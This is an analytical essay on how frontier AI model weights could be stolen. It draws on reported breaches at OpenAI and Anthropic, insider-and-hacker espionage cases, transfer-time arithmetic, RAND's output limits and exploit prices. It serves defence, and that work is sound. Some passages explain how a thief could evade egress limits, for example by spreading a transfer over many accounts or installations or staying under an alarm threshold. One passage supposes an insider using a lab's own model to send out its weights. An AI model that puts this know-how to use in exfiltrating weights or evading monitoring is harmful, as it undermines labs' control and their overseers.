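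NDTV adds that the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI replied that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both could be true, since staff may well have discussed GPT-4 in those channels. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after the breach. He worried about what China could learn by infiltrating the company, and an infiltrator could easily learn it from a channel that every employee can read. A chat system would not normally hold model weights, however.

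*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI started with a flaw in OpenAI's public help forum and reached the company's internal code repositories in less than 72 hours. The flaw was in how the forum software, made by an outside company called Discourse, handled images. The researchers combined it with a weakness in OpenAI's own sign-in system, which let tokens from forum logins also work on ChatGPT. Some forum users were OpenAI employees who had connected their ChatGPT accounts to the company's code. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help find and exploit the image flaw.

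rootxharsh and colleagues got into the forum early on 25 July 2026 and reported the problem a few hours later. That afternoon they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main code store, as proof that they had access, and then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix roughly 14 hours after the first report. It later paid them $6,500, but noted that its rules excluded testing of the forum and that the payment was only for the flaw on its own side.

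OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had resolved both issues, narrowed what forum tokens could do, and cancelled the affected tokens, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. People familiar with the company told Mint that the code store holds many of the techniques that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient. They don't think it contains the weights, and OpenAI says it doesn't. A state with the same access could have stolen very valuable research, but to take the weights it would still have had to find out where they were and get into those systems.

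In October 2026, Cathedral Systems found a way into Anthropic's internal data. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, had been testing Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The business magazine Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, says Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way through it to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

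Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that, according to Anthropic, nobody reached source code or weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company cut off the access the same day and kept the affected services disconnected until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

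The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to the minimum, in line with normal practice. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that both have an interest in their version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and companies, so an alarming report helps advertise its services. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request and thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. His view seems the most useful, since he was not a party to the dispute.

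An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told reporters that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. Cathedral's founders include a former chief data officer of the Pentagon, so "kids" understates their experience. But the official is surely right that a capable state could get into a lab's sales and personnel systems. The contrast between Cathedral's two attempts is more informative. Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, at least by Anthropic's account, but it broke into the suppliers' software in half a day.

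Suppliers can also expose a model in other ways. In April 2026 The Next Web reported that a group had gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had held the model back from general release. A contractor reportedly helped, so the intrusion was not purely remote. The reported breach also involved using the model, which is different from copying its weights.

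### From office systems to the weights

Infobae describes each AI lab as two companies. One builds the model under tight security, while the other pays salaries, sells licences and chats on Slack with the same tools as any ordinary business. This helps explain why the intruders got in where they did. But the article also claims that the incidents "bounced off" the wall around the models, and there is no public evidence that any of the intruders tested it. rootxharsh and colleagues stopped within about two hours of getting into employees' accounts because they didn't want to see sensitive data. Cathedral says it limited itself too. Nobody has shown that the 2023 hacker was looking for weights.

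Even if all three had tried for the weights and failed, that would be weak evidence, because three attempts that each had a 60% chance of success would all fail about 6% of the time. The statements that nobody reached the weights also come mainly from the companies themselves, and the list omits any intrusion that a company has not discovered or disclosed. However, a break-in is not most of a theft. The intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that outsiders can get a foothold and useful credentials, but they reveal almost nothing about the last of the three parts of access, the move to the systems that hold the weights.

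A lab has the best chance of stopping a remote intrusion at that move. It can give the systems that hold the weights their own accounts and sign-in service, so that a token from the office network won't work there. The Hacktron intrusion worked because a forum sign-in gave access to ChatGPT, which gave access to the code. OpenAI responded by narrowing what a forum token could do. Under the same principle, no chat assistant, sales program or office account would be able to connect to the systems that store the weights.

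Complete isolation isn't possible, because people have to train the model, fix it and put it into service. Hackers who can't get in directly can therefore take over the computer of someone who has access. A lab can make this harder by requiring separate computers for work on the weights, with no email or web browsing, so that staff can't use them to open a link like the one in Operation Aurora. It can also require a second person to approve any copying of the weights. The restricted interface that RAND recommends would limit a hacker who takes over a researcher's session, just as it limits the researcher.

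Isolated systems also need software from outside. A lab can try out updates on a separate test system first, but a test of a few days could have missed the SolarWinds code, which stayed inactive for longer. Old connections are another way in. Midnight Blizzard got from a test system to the email of Microsoft's leaders because nobody had removed an application's outdated access rights. A lab that checks its isolation only at the design stage will miss connections that people add later for convenience. Even regular checks may not be enough, since Microsoft had rules for keeping its keys inside an isolated system and Storm-0558 still obtained one.

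If hackers get in, the lab may still notice them as they move around its systems. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it paid for detailed logs of who opened which mailbox, and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access. The lab also has to act quickly on an alert. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of what Cathedral was doing, but Cathedral still had time to read meeting transcripts and salaries. Stealing the weights would normally take longer, because hackers would have to cross more boundaries and move far more data, so a lab that responded just as slowly might still stop them.

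A much better test would be to let skilled outsiders keep going towards the weights until something stops them. OpenAI now employs both groups of intruders. It announced on 2 November 2026 that Cathedral's researchers would use its models to test the company's defences, and according to Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron will prioritise connections with third-party services. That is a sensible place to start, since both groups got in through another company's software. If the work extends to the systems that hold the weights, OpenAI will learn how likely intruders are to succeed in the last step, though it would have good reasons not to publish the answer.

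## Attacks that combine hackers and insiders

An intelligence service that wants a company's secrets can both hack the company and recruit one of its employees. A large service has people who do each, and they can help one another. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, describes Chinese cyber intrusions and recruited employees as parts of one campaign against American industry.

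An insider can give hackers their initial access, carry something into or out of a system that hackers can't reach, or tell them what the company's defenders know. Hackers can also steal personal data that helps those recruiting insiders decide whom to approach. At least one public case illustrates each of these, but the evidence ranges from FBI recordings to inference.

### The engine maker's office in Suzhou

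In October 2018 US prosecutors announced charges against ten people over the hacking of aerospace and technology companies between 2010 and 2015. Two of them, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, are officers of the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Prosecutors accuse them of directing employees of a French engine maker as well as hackers. The indictment does not name the company, but a federal appeals court identified it as Safran in a related case. Safran was developing a jet engine with an American partner while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to build a comparable one.

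According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018), a Jiangsu officer met Tian Xi, a product manager in the company's Suzhou office, at a restaurant in November 2013. The officer later arranged to bring Tian malware, and suggested that Tian take French colleagues to dinner so that he could pretend to run into them. In December the officer asked Tian three times whether the malware was in place. On 25 January 2014 Tian allegedly used a USB drive to install the malware on a company laptop, and texted the officer, "The horse was planted this morning."

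The hackers were trying to get in by email at the same time. On 17 January Gu Gen, who managed IT infrastructure and security in Suzhou, told the officer that the company was warning staff about a fake message from senior management. The officer asked Chai whether his group had written it, and Chai replied that they had sent one posing as network management. An employee with a USB drive could get the malware in even if every colleague heeded the warning, though prosecutors don't claim the email had failed.

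Gu allegedly helped again in February. American authorities had told the French that the infected laptop had contacted an internet domain the hackers controlled. When the company asked Gu to look into the domain, the officer passed the news to Chai, and within hours one of the conspirators deleted the domain. Outside hackers would normally have to guess whether anyone was investigating them. Even so, the malware had been in place for only about 25 days when it contacted the domain, and the two insiders, one of them responsible for security, didn't prevent people outside the company from noticing it.

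Tian, Gu and the others are charged and presumed innocent. Fortune (2018) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the allegations "purely groundless and fabricated". But some of the story came up at the trial of Yanjun Xu, another Jiangsu officer, whom a Cincinnati jury convicted in 2021 of conspiring to steal aviation secrets. He received 20 years in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* states that the trial evidence showed Xu recruiting insiders at the French company's facility in China and directing one of them to plant malware on a French colleague's computer.

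The guilty verdict does not by itself prove the allegations about the Safran hack. Xu argued on appeal that some jurors might have relied on that hack and others on his later attempt to steal from GE Aviation. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Xu* (2024) because jurors had to agree that there was a conspiracy, but not on any particular act in it.

The indictment is also evidence that hackers often manage without an insider. Prosecutors describe five intrusions in some detail and name insiders in only one. In the other four, the hackers used methods such as deceptive emails, hijacked domains and infected websites. They used one of the French company's web domains to infect an Oregon supplier in September 2014, and allegedly stole the supplier's data until the following May.

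### The offer to a Tesla employee

The evidence is stronger in a case from 2020, because the FBI recorded most of the negotiation. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Kriuchkov* (2020), a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov contacted an acquaintance who worked for a company in Nevada, travelled there, and paid for the employee and some friends to visit Lake Tahoe. At a bar on 3 August, he offered the employee $500,000 to put malware into the company's network. The employee told the company, which called the FBI. Fortune (2020) reported that Elon Musk had confirmed the company was Tesla.

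With agents listening, the employee asked for $1 million, and Kriuchkov's associates agreed. The employee would plant the malware, leave the computer running for six to eight hours, and describe the network's permissions and procedures. Kriuchkov said the gang would pay $250,000 for malware designed for that network. The hackers would then copy Tesla's data and threaten to publish it, hoping to collect about $4 million. They also planned to flood the network with traffic to distract security staff with what looked like a failed attack from outside.

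Kriuchkov pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2021. A judge sentenced him to roughly the time he had already served, followed by deportation, according to The Independent. His plea confirms the plan, but other things he told the employee remain unproven. He claimed that the gang had used insiders at several other companies, and that one of them still worked for the same company three and a half years later. If he was telling the truth, some attacks recorded as hacking involved an undiscovered insider. But he was trying to reassure a nervous recruit, so he had a reason to make these claims up.

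Charles Carmakal of the security company FireEye thought the gang could have attacked "from thousands of miles away without risking any asset", according to Automotive Report's *Russian man pleads guilty in Nevada to plot to extort Tesla*. Recruiting an insider still made some sense, because the insider would have supplied knowledge of the network as well as a way in. But Carmakal's point applies to many hybrid attacks. If hackers can probably get in by themselves, recruiting an insider adds a risk for little benefit.

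### Carrying malware into Natanz

Recruiting an insider makes more sense when hackers can't break in remotely. The control systems at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant weren't connected to the internet, as The Times of Israel notes. In 2007 somebody got Stuxnet, malware attributed to the United States and Israel, into those systems to sabotage the plant's uranium centrifuges. Press accounts agree that a person with access to the plant carried it in, but differ on who it was.

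In 2019 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer. According to NL Times' summary of the report, *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), he entered Natanz several times as a technician for an installation company and gathered information about the control systems. The Americans and Israelis used this information to adapt the malware, and around September 2007 he brought it in on a USB stick. Four intelligence sources confirmed to de Volkskrant that the Dutch had contributed.

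De Volkskrant changed its account in 2024 after interviewing dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch services. It identified the man as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer living in Dubai who died in a motorbike crash two years after the operation, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). He may have installed the malware on a water pump, although OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* calls the exact method unclear. No court has tested either version, and the newspaper replaced a central fact after five years, which is a good reason to treat the details with caution.

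It is also uncertain whether van Sabben was a knowing insider. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) relays the newspaper's finding that neither he nor the AIVD knew the details of the operation or what the malware was. The attack was a hybrid if he knew he was secretly helping an intelligence service, even if he had no idea what the code would do. If he thought he was only fitting a pump, the attack would have to count as a remote intrusion, even though he brought the malware in himself.

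Stuxnet is a warning to AI labs that people can still carry malware into a disconnected system. It is weaker evidence about theft, because the saboteurs didn't need to get anything out.

### Stolen files and the choice of recruits

Hackers can also do their part before there is any insider. Hackers stole 21.5 million background-check records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles the checks for most government employees. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that the earliest traces of the hackers dated from 2012, and that the agency had kept such poor logs that investigators could never establish everything they took. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee wrote the investigation's report, and the committee blamed a foreign adversary.

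Background checks look for anything that somebody could use to blackmail an employee, so the results are valuable to a recruiter. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel to the US National Security Agency, called the data "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", Inverse reported. The files were certainly stolen, but the claim that recruiters then used them is an inference from what they contain.

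The Xu case offers better evidence that recruiters want this kind of information. Xu gave Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, the names of at least nine possible recruits in America, and Ji sent him background reports on them. A jury convicted Ji in 2022. The OPM hackers got similar information about millions of people, many of whom held security clearances.

An intrusion that reaches only a lab's office systems could therefore still help someone steal the weights. A foreign intelligence service with the access that Cathedral had at Anthropic might learn who runs the training systems and who has reason to feel underpaid. If it used that information to recruit an insider, the intrusion would become part of a hybrid attack.

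### What the combination changes

In a hybrid attack, hackers and insiders can each handle tasks the other would find difficult. Hackers don't have to trick staff into plugging in a USB drive if an employee will do it willingly. An employee who can reach the machines but can't decrypt the data on them can leave that to the hackers. Cooperation can also weaken multi-party authorisation, which requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. An insider who is one of the approvers could meet this requirement if hackers had taken over a second approver's account.

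Suppose a technician who maintains the machines that hold the weights has almost no chance of decrypting the file, and the hackers have the same chances as in the first invented example. Working together, they leave each step to whichever partner has the better chance of completing it.

| Step | Hackers alone | Technician alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a copy | 20% | 100% | 100% |
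| Reading it | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Moving it out | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Enough time | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Whole theft | 1% | 1% | 6.25% |

If the hackers and the technician each tried separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 2%, so working together roughly triples their chance of success.

But the 6.25% chance applies only if the technician has already agreed to help. With the earlier example's 50% chance of recruiting someone under a false flag, the hybrid's chance of success falls to about 3%. With the 9% chance for an open approach, it falls to about 0.6%, below the hackers' 1% chance alone. With these numbers, recruitment has to work more than 16% of the time for the hybrid to be the better choice. A failed approach could also alert the lab and reduce the hackers' chance.

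The calculation also assumes that a partner's chance of success at one step doesn't depend on who carried out the others. For example, it gives the hackers the same 25% chance of reading the file even when the technician provided the access. Their chance might be higher, because the technician could tell them where the lab keeps its keys. But the partners also share the risk of discovery. If the lab finds the malware, it will ask who had access to the machine, and if it suspects the technician, it will search that machine. If this shared risk halved the chance of having enough time, the total would fall to about 3% before recruitment, and to about 1.6% with a false-flag approach.

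The public cases suggest that this shared risk is large. The Tesla plan ended because the first employee Kriuchkov approached reported it, and by then Kriuchkov had left a trail of messages, hotel bookings and rental cars. Police arrested Xu in Belgium in April 2018, when he went to meet a GE Aviation engineer who was cooperating with the FBI. Agents found messages about Xu's intelligence work on the phones they seized from him and a colleague. But these cases are public because they went wrong, so they probably exaggerate how often partners give each other away.

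AI could reduce the number of people needed for a hybrid attack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, published in July 2026, raises the possibility that a malicious insider could take control of a lab's own model and use it to send its weights to a foreign government. The article gives no example of this. If a model could do the hackers' part, an insider would have the benefits of a hybrid attack without a human partner who might reveal the plan.

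### How to count a hybrid

A tally that counts every theft as the work of either an "insider" or a "hacker" needs a rule for cases that involve both. The rule could depend on who provided the first access, who took the data out, or whether any insider knowingly helped. The table applies each rule to the Safran case as prosecutors describe it, the Tesla plan as if it had worked, and an invented theft in which hackers steal a lab's personnel files and a recruiter uses them to find an employee who copies the weights.

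| Case | First access | Who takes the data out | Any knowing insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safran, as charged | Insider | Hackers | Insider |
| Tesla, if it had worked | Insider | Hackers | Insider |
| Personnel files, then a recruit | Hackers | Insider | Insider |

Investigators may also know too little to apply the rule. The Tesla gang planned to make its attack look external, so if the employee had agreed, the company might have recorded it as hacking under all three rules. Conversely, hackers who use a stolen login could be mistaken for insiders. Some cases fit neither category well. While aviation experts visiting China were at dinner with their hosts, Xu worked with colleagues to hack or copy the computers in the experts' hotel rooms. If the visitors suspected nothing, there was no insider, but the spies were not working remotely either.

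How combined attacks are classified can determine which route appears more likely. Suppose there have been ten thefts of weights: four by hackers alone, three by insiders alone, and three in which an insider planted malware and hackers took the weights. Insiders account for six of the ten if every theft involving a knowing insider is counted as theirs, but hackers account for seven if thefts are classified by who took the weights out.

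## How the size of the weights affects each route

Anyone stealing a frontier model must either move far more data than Linwei Ding took from Google or shrink the model first. Whether the size of the weights hinders hackers more than insiders depends mainly on who can physically reach the machines and how many accounts the thief controls.

### From parameters to terabytes

Engineers also call a model's weights its parameters. The size of the file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up:

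size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Frontier labs don't usually publish parameter counts for their secret models, so an open model is the best guide. Mistral Large 4, whose weights anyone can download, has 1.05 trillion parameters in total, according to Mistral (2026). The weights take up about 2.1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, and about 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

Using fewer bits rounds each number more coarsely. A number can take 65,536 values at 16 bits but only 16 at 4 bits, so the model loses some accuracy. The loss is often tolerable, and RAND advises labs to assume that a 4-bit copy would still perform well. A thief who can run code where the weights are stored can make the smaller copy before sending anything out. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, takes up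 about 75% less disk space than at 16 bits.

A thief can't shrink the file this way if the lab already stores the model at 4 bits. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, to work with 4-bit weights. A user on Hugging Face, a site that hosts the model, pointed out that converting it to 4 bits again would leave the file the same size. The formula gives 1.4 TB for this model, while iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* puts the download at about 1.56 TB. The difference is probably because compressed files also contain scaling factors and often keep some parts at higher precision.

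### How long a copy takes to move

The transfer time follows from the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

The table gives times at full speed, with nobody else using the connection. The last column is for a portable drive that can write 1 GB a second.

| Copy | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | Portable drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 17 minutes |
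| Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits (2.1 TB) | 28 minutes | 47 hours | 35 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits (0.5 TB) | 7 minutes | 12 hours | 9 minutes |

Size alone therefore gives little protection. Someone with unrestricted use of a fast connection could take a full copy in about an hour. Size becomes a real obstacle only if the lab slows the connection or notices the transfer and cuts it off.

### Carrying a copy out of the building

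The best argument that size favours insiders is that they can carry the weights out by hand. An employee who can plug a drive into the right machine avoids any alarm or speed limit on outgoing network traffic. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold one terabyte, which is enough for the 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4. Hackers working from abroad would need an accomplice to do this, which would make the attack a hybrid.

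But the employee has to be where the weights are, and most of a lab's staff work in offices far from its data centres. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to persuade frontier engineers to move to the desert to be near the machines. An engineer in the office would first have to copy the weights over the network to a local computer, and the lab could notice or block that transfer too.

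Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on defences against the most capable states, said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected labs to phase this out. An employee with a readable copy on a laptop could take it home. If the weights are only on servers, data-centre technicians are best placed to carry them out, but they may work for a cloud company and may not be able to decrypt what they copy.

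To prevent physical removal, RAND suggests that labs disable USB ports or fill them with epoxy, ban phones and drives near the machines, and search the premises for unauthorised devices. For researchers who need unrestricted access to the weights, it suggests a room with no outside connections, which nobody may enter or leave with electronic storage. A thief there could take only what they could memorise or write down. RAND expects it to become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

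Under its strictest recommendations, any storage device that leaves an isolated network should hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that means 10 GB per device, so a thief would have to get 100 devices past the guards to steal a full copy, or 25 if the weights were first reduced from 16-bit to 4-bit.

Insiders may also know what normal traffic looks like. An engineer who sends new models to other data centres knows when large transfers usually happen, which destinations look ordinary and which alerts colleagues tend to ignore. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. Under that rule, the engineer would have to hide the theft inside an approved copy or persuade the others to approve a false destination.

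### Hiding a copy in the traffic

Hackers can learn the same patterns if they stay long enough, and a busy data centre gives them heavy traffic to hide in. Labs back up training runs, send models to the sites that serve customers and bring in training data, so an alarm triggered by every terabyte transferred would go off constantly. RAND repeats a rumour that the training data for GPT-4 came to more than 10 TB.

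However, most of this traffic comes into the lab or moves between its own sites. The answers sent to customers are mainly text, which takes up little space. A terabyte going to an unfamiliar address is much more suspicious than one going to another of the lab's data centres, so heavy traffic hides a theft well mainly when the lab doesn't check where the data is going.

A thief can also send the data slowly. Spreading 1 TB over the 14 months that the SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed would require only about 220 kbit/s, less than a typical video call uses. A patient employee could do the same. But if the theft takes more than a year, newer models may overtake the stolen one before it is complete. The thief also needs access to the same version of the weights throughout, because pieces of different versions may not work together.

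Over a network, the size of the weights hinders an insider and a hacker equally if they have the same access. Size gives the insider a large advantage only if they can physically reach a readable copy. A hacker may have the advantage if they can take over many accounts or servers and send a small part of the file through each.

### RAND's output limits

An output limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. RAND describes a server on which researchers can run any code. They upload code and data through one connection and receive results through another, which might allow only 400 KB an hour. At that rate, moving 1 TB out would take about 285 years.

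RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month to use as they wish, and limiting the number of accounts to, for example, fifty. If the model takes up 1 TB, one account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to send out a full copy. Fifty accounts working together would need 20 months, or five months if the weights are stored at 16 bits and the thief first makes a 4-bit copy.

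A thief might not need the whole model either. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some parts of the model. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion parameters at a time, about 5% of its total. Stealing 5% wouldn't be enough to run it properly, because different tokens use different parts. But RAND thinks a portion such as 25% might provide dangerous capabilities.

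A quarter of a 4-bit copy is one-sixteenth the size of the 16-bit file. RAND advises labs to assume the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, and preferably smaller still, since thieves may find other ways to save space. The table shows how this changes the times for a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits. The last column assumes that all accounts together can send out no more than 1% of the model's size a year, another figure RAND suggests.

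| What the thief takes | Size | One account | Fifty accounts | Total limit of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1 TB | 83 years | 20 months | 100 years |
| 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months | 25 years |
| Effective size, at a tenth | 100 GB | 8 years | 2 months | 10 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 5 years | 5 weeks | 6 years |

A limit per person therefore protects well against a lone insider, who would probably leave the company or lose interest before finishing the copy. It protects much less well against an intruder who controls many accounts. Taking over fifty accounts one by one would be difficult, especially if each login needs a physical security key, but a hacker who compromises the sign-in system, as Storm-0558 did with a stolen signing key, may not have to. An insider who administers the accounts might have the same advantage.

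A lab therefore also needs a limit on the total. RAND's two figures are inconsistent for a model of this size, since fifty quotas of 1 GB a month add up to 600 GB a year, or 60% of the model, while the suggested total is 1%. Keeping to that total would leave each of the fifty researchers an average of only about 17 MB a month. A shared total also helps because legitimate work uses up some of it. A thief can take only what is left, unless they are willing to interrupt other people's work and draw attention to themselves.

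The same problem can arise with whole installations. To defend against state hackers, RAND recommends using hardware, such as a low-bandwidth cable, to limit the data leaving a protected installation to perhaps 5% of the model's size a year, though it says setting the figure accurately needs more research. A lab may run many installations, each with its own copy of the weights. An intruder who controlled twenty of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the full model within a year.

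### Whether the limits are worth their cost

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought the limits wouldn't stop thieves and would severely harm that work.

The supporters plausibly think researchers could manage with a 1 GB quota. RAND notes that people can't read more than about 100 bits a second. At that speed, someone reading day and night for a month would get through about 32 MB, roughly a thirtieth of the quota.

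But researchers who study how a model works internally often record the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, then analyse them by computer. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. Recording them all takes 3.2 MB per token, so a 1 GB quota would cover only about 300 tokens, less than a page of text. The researchers could analyse the numbers on the protected server and take out only the results. That would require different tools, and RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for debugging and studying models needs full access to the weights.

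Serving customers raises a similar difficulty. For a 1 TB model, RAND's hardware limit of 5% a year averages about 13 kbit/s. If a token takes up four bytes, that is roughly 400 tokens a second, enough for eight answers at once at 50 tokens a second each. A popular service would need either a very large number of installations or a looser limit, and with a looser limit it would have to rely more on checking that the outgoing data is really text for customers. The experts who disagreed about whether costs would be low or high may have had different kinds of work in mind.

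The claim that limits are ineffective is harder to assess. It is convincing for a limit that exists only in software, because an intruder who controls the software can switch it off. It is also convincing if the limit doesn't cover an extra copy of the weights or a forgotten maintenance connection. It is much less convincing for a hardware limit that covers every connection, because an attacker would have to change the equipment, carry a copy out or wait years.

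RAND accepts that the approach would fail if small models became dangerous enough to need the same protection. A model with 30 billion parameters takes only 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so fifty quotas of 1 GB would be enough for three copies in a month. Size does not protect an algorithm from theft, since Thiergart points out that it may be only a couple of lines of code.

Strict review can make a generous limit safer. For its most isolated networks, RAND would let up to 50 GB leave each month, the same as the fifty researchers' quotas combined. But releases should be rare, and several people would have to examine and approve each one, so an intruder would gain little from fifty stolen accounts.

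### What labs have adopted

Anthropic has put a version of this idea into practice. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company announced tighter security for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The measures included what Anthropic called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model's weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing the weights, the security systems can block the traffic. The company also requires two people to authorise access to the weights.

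An alarm for unusual traffic is less strict than RAND's fixed limits, and a patient thief may be able to avoid triggering it. If the alarm went off only when outgoing traffic was more than 1 Mbit/s above normal, a thief who stayed just under that level could take 1 TB in about 93 days, or a 250 GB compressed copy in about 23. Anthropic expected to lower its limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to finish before the company noticed. Its announcement gave no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

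Anthropic reported a benefit that doesn't depend on the exact limit. To introduce the controls, its staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. That knowledge should help against both routes, because a lab that knows its normal traffic can more easily notice an unusual transfer, whether an insider or a hacker makes it. However, Anthropic presented the controls as protection against non-state attackers, so they are not evidence that it could stop a state's best hackers.

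There is less evidence about the industry as a whole. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier labs were moving from the second of RAND's five security levels to the third, which is the first to include researcher quotas. The favourable rating in *Closing the AI Security Gap* covers the attackers that the third level is meant to stop. But a lab could earn that rating through other defences, so it doesn't show that most labs limit their output, or how strict any limits are.

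## What each route costs the attacker

The longer a theft takes, the more it costs, because the attacker has to pay people the whole time. The first table of invented figures gave each attempt a single cost, $100,000 for an intrusion and $500,000 for an insider. In practice, an attacker pays some costs once and others on every attempt, so whether hacking is cheaper than recruiting an insider depends on how many operations share the one-off costs.

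### A formula for the cost of one theft

The attacker's average cost per successful theft is

(F/n + m + dL) / p

F is the fixed cost of the tools, and n is the number of operations that use them. The marginal cost, m, covers the staff time, servers and payments for one more operation. Each attempt has a probability d of exposure, which would cause a loss L, such as an officer's arrest or a diplomatic row. Together these make up the expected cost of one attempt. Dividing this by p, the chance of success, gives the cost per success, as in the first table.

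In an example with invented numbers, hackers spend $10 million on tools. Each operation then costs $1 million to run, plus an expected loss of $1 million from exposure. Recruiting an employee costs $5 million, plus an expected loss of $2 million. Both routes succeed one time in five.

| | Hacking, tools used once | Hacking, tools used twice | Hacking, tools used 20 times | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
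| Share of fixed cost (F/n) | $10m | $5m | $0.5m | – |
| Marginal cost (m) | $1m | $1m | $1m | $5m |
| Expected loss (dL) | $1m | $1m | $1m | $2m |
| Cost per attempt | $12m | $7m | $2.5m | $7m |
| Cost per success | $60m | $35m | $12.5m | $35m |

Recruitment is much cheaper if the hackers use their tools only once. The two routes cost the same at two uses, and hacking is cheaper after that. The recruitment column has no fixed cost because someone recruited at one lab usually can't open another lab's files. This is a simplification because an intelligence service can reuse its trained officers and some of its cover stories.

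### What exploits sell for

Some brokers publish what they will pay for exploits, the programs or techniques that take advantage of software flaws. *Edge Under Siege*, from TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, collects several of these lists. The most useful is from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that set aside $30 million for purchases in 2024 and whose list was still online in April 2026. All the figures below are prices the broker advertises to sellers, not records of sales.

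| What the exploit does | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner | $5m–$7m |
| Takes over an Android phone in the same way | $5m |
| Takes over a desktop computer through the Chrome browser | $1.5m |
| Escapes from a virtual machine to the server running it | $500,000 |
| Takes over a Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint server | $250,000 |
| Gains greater rights on a Windows or Linux computer | $100,000 |
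| Takes over a Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 |

ForkLog reports the same top offers for phone exploits. But these matter less for a theft of weights than the lower prices for other exploits, because labs keep weights on servers. Someone who paid full price for the Chrome exploit, the virtual-machine escape, a Linux exploit and a firewall exploit would spend $2.2 million. The $10 million in the example would therefore also cover spares and a team to test and maintain the tools.

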